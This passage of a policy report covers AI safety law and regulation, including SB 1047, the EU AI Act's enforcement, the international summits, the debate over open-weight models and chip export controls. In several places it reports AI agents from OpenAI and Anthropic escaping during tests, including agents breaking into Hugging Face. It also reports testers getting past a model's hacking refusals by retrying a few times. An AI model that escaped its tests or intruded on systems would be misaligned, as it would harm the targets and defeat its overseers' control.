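- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, before training began;
- be able to shut down promptly its training and every copy under their control;
- write and follow a safety plan, and publish a version with trade secrets and security details removed;
- test the model before release, and keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
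- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights wouldn't have had to disable copies on other people's computers, which would have been impossible.

SB 1047 would also have put duties on the owners of large computing clusters. The California State Assembly described these as know-your-customer requirements, combined with the ability to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model. *SB 1047* would have required owners to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a covered model. The duties applied to domestic as well as foreign customers, so they were broader than those in the Senate bill. They were hardware measures but not chip-level controls, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer without any special function in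 the chip. They would not have stopped a developer that owned its own cluster and ignored the law.

### The fight over the bill

Supporters presented SB 1047 as a modest step. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page promoting the bill, said that it applied to very few developers and that many of them already did similar testing. Those developers had promised the White House in 2023 that they would do such testing, and the bill would have turned their promises into duties that the state's attorney general could enforce. Pillsbury, a law firm, put the penalty at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

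Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that national security was a matter for the federal government. Others objected that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated harmful uses, and Pillsbury also noted that it applied to every large model, regardless of its potential for harm. Anthropic was critical at first, but after amendments it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

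The most serious dispute was about open-weight models. The bill held developers responsible for copies of their models that other people had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on additional data, as long as the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Critics feared that no company would publish weights if it could be held responsible for what strangers did with them. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, so a company that had tested its model properly could still publish it. Both arguments had merit. Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard, but nobody knew what a court would expect of a developer when strangers can easily remove a model's safeguards. A cautious company might have kept its weights private because of that uncertainty.

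Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Legal Dive reported that he was still open to a state law based on evidence, especially if Congress failed to act.

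Newsom was right that compute is a poor measure of danger for specialized models, but that is a reason to add a rule for them, as Biden's order did for biology. It hardly justifies having no rule for large models. Judging a system by where it is deployed works well for software that approves loans or reads X-rays, but not for general chatbots. A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous because of what it can do and who is using it, and it may be deployed just like any other chatbot. Wiener responded that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

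### What the states passed later

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticized, but requires much less of developers. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish reports on new models when they release them, and report serious safety incidents to the state. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the definition of catastrophic risk, which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

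SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no customer checks for computing clusters and no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. As the bill advanced, its sponsors also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly. In effect, California adopted SB 1047's transparency requirements without the provisions that could have stopped a release, so a company can largely comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

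Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Another California bill of 2025, SB 813, proposed giving developers some protection in lawsuits if they voluntarily had their safety practices certified by private organizations approved by the state. It did not pass that year.

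Developers have long complained that they could face 50 different sets of rules, and the Trump administration wants a single national policy that would override state laws (preemption). Congress resisted at first, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

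## What did other governments and international bodies choose?

The European Union already had a binding law on frontier models when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is best known for regulating particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models themselves. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including American developers, which faced no federal safety law at home.

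### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models of their time and any others with an equivalent impact. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. The Commission can change the threshold on its own as algorithms and hardware improve, which the secretary of commerce could not do under the Senate bill.

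A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's text of *Article 52*. The second condition matters more because a run of 10^25 operations can take less than two weeks, so a deadline counted only from the crossing could expire after training had finished. Developers reserve their computing power well in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), so they usually know beforehand that they will cross the threshold.

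With its notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Commission guidelines require these arguments to rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on a model could submit test results showing that it is much weaker than its rivals, but a promise to deploy the model only in harmless products would be a poor argument. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model keeps its classification.

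The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include compute, the number of weights, and the quality or size of the training data. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This is a sensible answer to Newsom's complaint about smaller models, though it depends on the Commission finding out about them.

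### What the developers must do

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Article 53* exempts providers of open-weight models under a free license from the first two duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. Companies may therefore publish the weights of their most powerful models, but doing so doesn't exempt them from any duties.

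For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives four more duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from the model's development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
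- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Unlike the Senate bill, the Act covers loss of control.

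A code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail to these duties, which are too general to specify which tests an engineer should run. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework, define levels of risk they won't accept, report on each model before release and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

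It is still unclear who counts as a competent outside evaluator. In June 2026, less than two months before enforcement began, the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission starts by requesting information and can then evaluate the model itself. Finally, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it (the Commission's *Article 93*).

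Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or ignoring such a request. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum is €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for an evaluation, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of a violation. The EU doesn't require developers to get a license before a release, but the Commission can stop a release, which no US federal agency could do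 under Biden's order or Trump's.

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Some requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Most went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

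The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents with Anthropic's models were a harder test of the EU's AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, because the agents had escaped during tests and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

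A Commission official said that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This reading is hard to support, because the exemption depends on what a model is used for and whether it has been released, not on where its effects are felt. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported another theory in December, which treats the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That fits the text better, at least for models that the companies later sold, because Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, but the courts may have to decide. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, while the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information.

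The incidents also showed the limits of mandatory reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A small staff makes these problems harder to fix. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported that only 40 people at the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

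### Britain's route of testing and summits

The British government focused on testing and diplomacy instead of passing a law. In November 2023 it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which might differ, but accepted no thresholds, deadlines or duties. The declaration's value was diplomatic, since the United States and China both signed the same description of the danger.

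Britain also created an AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, with its own technical staff to test models. Leading companies had agreed at Bletchley that governments should test new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access. By the end of the year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, though the arrangement remained voluntary. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but its AI policy update of September 2026 listed no such bill.

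At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Britain hosted with South Korea, sixteen companies made more specific promises. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI. By signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

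At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, though not China, agreed to work on shared thresholds for intolerable risk, such as the point at which a model would meaningfully help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons. These would have prevented each company from deciding for itself which risks were intolerable. The Paris summit ended without agreement on any thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its final statement.

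### How well did the companies keep their promises?

Most of the well-known developers published a framework. Of the 20 companies that had signed by March 2025, METR counted 12 that had published one. The frameworks mostly consist of if-then rules, in which the company names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it.

Such rules have sometimes changed what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI likewise restricted Astra's cyber abilities after rating the model Critical. Both companies could add their safeguards and still launch their products.

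The promise to stop altogether is much harder to keep, and Anthropic has weakened its own. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

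Under the new policy, Anthropic could keep developing a model that it couldn't make acceptably safe, as long as a rival was close behind. That is very hard to reconcile with the Seoul text it signed in May 2024, which has no exception for competition. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful companies take the lead and the world may be no safer. But that argument was just as good when Anthropic signed.

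It may not formally be a breach, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. OpenAI had already added a related exception in April 2025, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to say so publicly if it did this, and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Such voluntary promises are least reliable when competition is most intense. A law that applies to every competitor at least removes the excuse that others will go ahead anyway.

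### China's registration system and safety framework

China had binding rules before the EU did, but they were mainly about information. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to stop, remove and report illegal content. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies need the regulator's consent to launch a public chatbot, which gives it more power over releases than the EU has.

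For the assessment, a technical standard from February 2024 requires the provider to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The 31 risks are mostly about forbidden political content, discrimination, business secrets and personal rights, so a model could presumably pass even if it were very good at finding flaws in software. The Interim Measures also exempt organizations that don't offer their models to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

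The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, is much closer to the Western debate. It warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. It recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities exceed an unspecified threshold. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding.

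### Many signatures, few duties

The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its 11 actions include testing for weapons risks, offensive cyber abilities and self-replication. The code is voluntary. Since 2025, companies have been able to describe their compliance in a questionnaire run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but nobody verifies the answers.

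The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty in this group. The United States, Britain and the EU signed its Framework Convention on AI on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. It binds only the parties that ratify it, which must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Parties needn't apply it to activities that protect national security, and defense is outside its scope. A country could probably comply without asking developers whether their models help people make pathogens.

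The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding general resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The US-led resolution, adopted in March, called for safe and trustworthy AI and excluded military uses. The Chinese-led resolution, adopted in July, focused on helping poorer countries develop AI. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that fits Beijing's complaints about export controls.

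An international network of AI safety institutes, with nine countries and the EU as members, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members share methods and have run joint tests, the first on one of Meta's open-weight models. They agreed only to cooperate, and the network has no authority over developers.

### Why did none of them require a control inside a chip?

None of these instruments required a chip to report or limit its own use. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, but the developer adds up the operations from its own records. The duty to protect a model's physical infrastructure is meant to keep intruders out. If the Commission demands access to the machines that host a model, the developer must provide it.

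The EU's code of practice comes closest to hardware controls. Its measures for protecting unreleased model weights include "confidential computing", in which a processor shields data even while working on it and can prove to others that the protection is on. But this is meant to prevent theft from the developer, not to restrict the chip's owner.

This is partly because the leading AI chips of 2024 came from American designers, above all Nvidia. Britain, the EU and most other summit participants had no designers of comparable importance, though the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and South Korea makes the memory. China had Huawei, but the country was also the main target of American export controls, so it was unlikely to propose a device for enforcing them. Its 2024 framework listed foreign restrictions on chips as a risk to AI's supply chain, and it later objected strongly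 to American plans for tracking chips.

A government can regulate a product without hosting its manufacturer. The EU made Apple change the charging port on its phones, and it could in principle set conditions for AI chips sold in Europe. But such a rule would reach only the chips in Europe, and most frontier models are trained in the United States. Because European customers use those models, the EU has far more influence over developers through conditions on selling models than through conditions on selling chips.

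These governments also wanted to prevent harms that a chip can't detect. A processor does the same kind of arithmetic whether a model is unfairly rejecting a job applicant, criticizing the Communist Party or translating a recipe. Chip-level controls were also immature and had attracted little attention when EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023. Five months later, US senators were still only asking in their roadmap whether such controls were feasible.

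## Should the release of powerful model weights be restricted?

Most of the rules described so far depend on the developer still controlling its model. A developer ordered to withdraw a model can't recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded, so whether to restrict the release of weights became a separate dispute.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its safeguards permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It can no longer watch for suspicious requests, ban users or repair a safeguard that turns out to be weak. Users can also train away the model's refusals, though AISI's testers didn't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of their hacking tasks, they got around the refusals by retrying a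 few times.

### The case for open release

Open-weight models are appealing partly because the developer loses control of them. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer, and the developer can't later change the model or withdraw it. Outside researchers can also examine the model's internals, which some kinds of safety research require.

Open weights also make AI cheaper. Any company with servers can offer the same model, so hosts compete and prices fall toward the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. The institute, a free-market think tank, worries that American developers have left this market to Chinese ones. It proposes that Congress let American labs cooperate on security without fear of antitrust lawsuits. In return, the labs would publish capable models on a regular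 schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

Supporters add that open models help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risks, replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both sides may be right about different defenders, because Hugging Face employs people who can use such a model at short notice and most hospitals don't.

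### The marginal risk test

In 2024, the usual way to weigh these claims was the "marginal risk" test, which counts only the danger that publication adds to what people can already do with closed models, earlier open models, search engines and other tools. A model's explanation of how to culture a bacterium adds no danger if a textbook explains it equally well. The test favored open release then, because experiments by RAND and OpenAI had found that models gave no statistically significant benefit over the internet alone.

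GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a useful example because AISI measured its hacking ability soon afterward. Before June, a criminal who wanted to break into a company's network could have used DeepSeek V4-Pro. He could also have tried a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but the provider might have noticed and closed his account.

AISI tested these models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, before stalling. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model weaker than Opus 4.5. A full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

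GLM-5.2 was therefore more useful to the criminal than the earlier open model. It gave him no ability that Opus 4.5 lacked, but it was cheaper and let him avoid the provider's monitoring. The added danger also depends on his target. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results apply more to neglected networks than to well-guarded ones. Publishing GLM-5.2 probably added a modest risk.

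Now suppose another company publishes an equally capable model a month later. The criminal already has GLM-5.2, so the second model adds almost nothing and passes the test easily. The test's main weakness is that each release in a long series can add very little danger while the total grows a lot. A regulator could instead compare every model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2024, but it would then block some releases that make no practical difference.

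### The NTIA's advice to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote the federal report on open weights that Biden's order had called for. It published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on July 30, after a public consultation. The law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) noted that the report used a marginal risk analysis, so it did not count dangers common to all AI against open weights.

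NTIA considered three options:

- restrict the availability of weights;
- keep evaluating open models and build the capacity to respond to dangers;
- accept or actively promote openness.

It recommended continued evaluation and advised against restrictions "at this time". It argued that open weights gave small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals access to tools they could not have built themselves.

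NTIA's advice applied to the models of 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA admitting that it had "relatively little insight" into future models. NTIA added that the marginal risks would be extremely difficult to quantify even with perfect predictions of a model's performance.

Evidence of a specific, serious danger from open weights would have been a reason to reconsider. NTIA wanted the government to gather such evidence, by compelling audits and disclosures if appropriate, and to prepare policy responses for different risk scenarios. But it left the government to decide exactly what finding should trigger a restriction.

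This was a reasonable position in July 2024, given how little the experiments had found. But waiting for evidence is riskier with weights than with most products, because the evidence may arrive after the weights are published, when a restriction can apply only to the next model. The policy also depended on close government monitoring, and the quarterly reports that BIS had planned never began.

### Export licenses for weights

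Some members of Congress wanted to give the government the power to restrict weights before the need arose. On May 8, 2024, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) with another Republican and two Democrats. McCaul said that BIS could stop shipments of advanced chips to China but lacked "clear legal authority" over exports of AI systems, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*.

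The U.S. House bill *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024) expressly counted weights as part of an AI system. It identified dangerous systems by nearly the same abilities as Biden's order and, like the order, did not exempt systems for having safeguards, but it set no compute threshold. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write a permanent definition.

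The bill would have let the president require Americans anywhere to obtain a license before exporting a covered system or doing work that supported one. For instance, an American engineer who helped a foreign company develop such a model might have needed a license. The bill had no exemption for open weights. People abroad can download a published file, so an administration could probably have treated publication as an export and required a license. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, but it went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

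The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without the new law. In the last week of the Biden administration, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters use ECCNs to determine which rules apply to a product. The same rule also set quotas for chip exports.

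A company would have needed a license to send such weights to any country, although an exception covered recipients based in 18 close U.S. partners, such as Japan and Britain. Foreign customers could still have used the models over the internet. BIS was mainly worried about theft, because a thief can send copies of the weights anywhere instantly. It also hoped to learn about the risks of each generation of models, and develop protections, before the weights spread around the world.

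BIS did not require a license for open weights, and it cited the NTIA report in explaining why. As a result, a developer would have needed a license to store a closed model above the threshold in Brazil but could have published the same weights for everyone, including the Chinese military, without one. The exemption had little immediate effect because no open-weight model had reached 10^26 training operations, but it would have mattered more as open models grew.

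Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody had to apply for a license under 4E091.

A year later, the same administration went further than Biden's rule. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The order treated the use of a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export, which Biden's rule had deliberately not covered.

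### How far behind are open-weight models?

The value of a control on a closed model depends on how soon an open model matches it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. To estimate the lag on each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

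For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on April 20, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4.

Epoch's standard for catching up is generous. It re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed labs don't always release their best models. The true lag is therefore probably longer than four months.

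In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking specifically, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from its performance on simulated networks such as The Last Ones, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't establish that the lag has grown again.

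Open models have also come close to the best closed models with surprisingly little computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of the threshold in BIS's rule. Yet it scored within two points of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of the previous August. The rule would not have covered Kimi K2.5 even without its exemption for open weights. A definition based on abilities, like the ENFORCE Act's, could have covered such a model if it proved dangerous.

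### What a short lag means for controls on closed models

Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so restricting a closed model mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. If the lag holds, an open-weight model without OpenAI's limits on hacking will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that closed ones made in the spring of 2026, so catching up could take longer.

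The deadline matters because Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessors. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra, with its safeguards off, took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time, at a median cost of $168. No human defenders were watching the network, and some Windows protections were off, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. But at that price, an attacker could try many companies.

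AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. A few months is often enough to write a fix but may not be enough to get it to every user. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A short delay would probably help even less against biological weapons, since people can't install a patch against a new pathogen.

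An American ban on publishing model weights would bind only developers under American law, and the leading open-weight models come from China. The Trump administration has considered banning specific Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* (July 2026). Such a ban could keep American companies from using a model, but criminals would ignore it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open weights, even though OpenAI was reportedly lobbying in private to restrict the Chinese models. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

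In August, the White House told companies that its voluntary testing program would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. He has a commercial interest in burdening cheaper rivals, but he is right to include open models, because a developer can't fix one after release. The government can still download and test a published model, as CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, did with GLM-5.2, but if the result is bad, it can only warn defenders.

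Congress could require American developers to pass a test before publishing their most capable models, but it has no such power over Moonshot or Z.ai. Washington has more influence over them earlier, when they need chips to train their models. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

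## How do export controls on AI chips work, and have they held?

The accusation against Moonshot is based on rules that BIS announced on October 7, 2022. The rules restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and machines for making the chips. They were aimed at the Chinese state, not at amateur bioterrorists like those considered in the red-team experiments. BIS expected advanced AI to help China's armed forces develop weapons and plan operations, and to help its security services monitor the population.

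### Which chips and which buyers

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it was both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Frontier models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so fast links were a reasonable sign that a chip was built for such training. But the links were easy to slow down, and Nvidia was soon selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the same processing power but slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, a rival to the leading American models of 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

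The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed this gap with a revision that took effect on November 17, 2023. Since then, an exporter has had to work through three steps:

1. **Measure the chip.** BIS dropped the test of link speed and set limits on a chip's total processing power and on its power per square millimeter.
2. **Check the destination and the buyer's owner.** The license requirement grew from China and Macau to a list that Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts at about 40 countries, some of them in the Middle East. It also followed companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever they operated. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license, while a Singaporean company did not.
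3. **Apply for a license.** For China, the other embargoed countries and companies based there, BIS started from a "presumption of denial", so the applicant had to show why it deserved an exception. For the other countries on the list, BIS presumed approval, and the license was mainly an opportunity to examine the buyer.

One public commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but still simplified the calculations.

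### Why the H100 was barred and the H20 was not

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). Chips can work with long, precise numbers or do more operations per second with shorter ones. To compare them fairly, BIS multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers:

- TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits
- Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimeters

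Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It rates the chip at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. Both chips use a piece of silicon measuring about 814 square millimeters.

- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP, and 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4
- H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370 TPP, and 2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

A chip faces the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times 4,800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that exporters could send a middle tier of chips below these limits to China after notifying BIS. This tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP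 was about 1% below 2,400 and its density about 9% below 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a license or a notice.

The density limit exists because a buyer could otherwise combine small chips that each fall below 4,800 TPP. Three chips of 1,600 TPP have the same total processing power as one chip of 4,800. If each has an area of 200 square millimeters, its density is 8, and BIS controls it even though its TPP is below 4,800.

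Neither formula counts memory. A chip running a trained model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which made it good for serving a model to millions of users, though poor for training a frontier model.

### The additions of December 2024 and the worldwide quota

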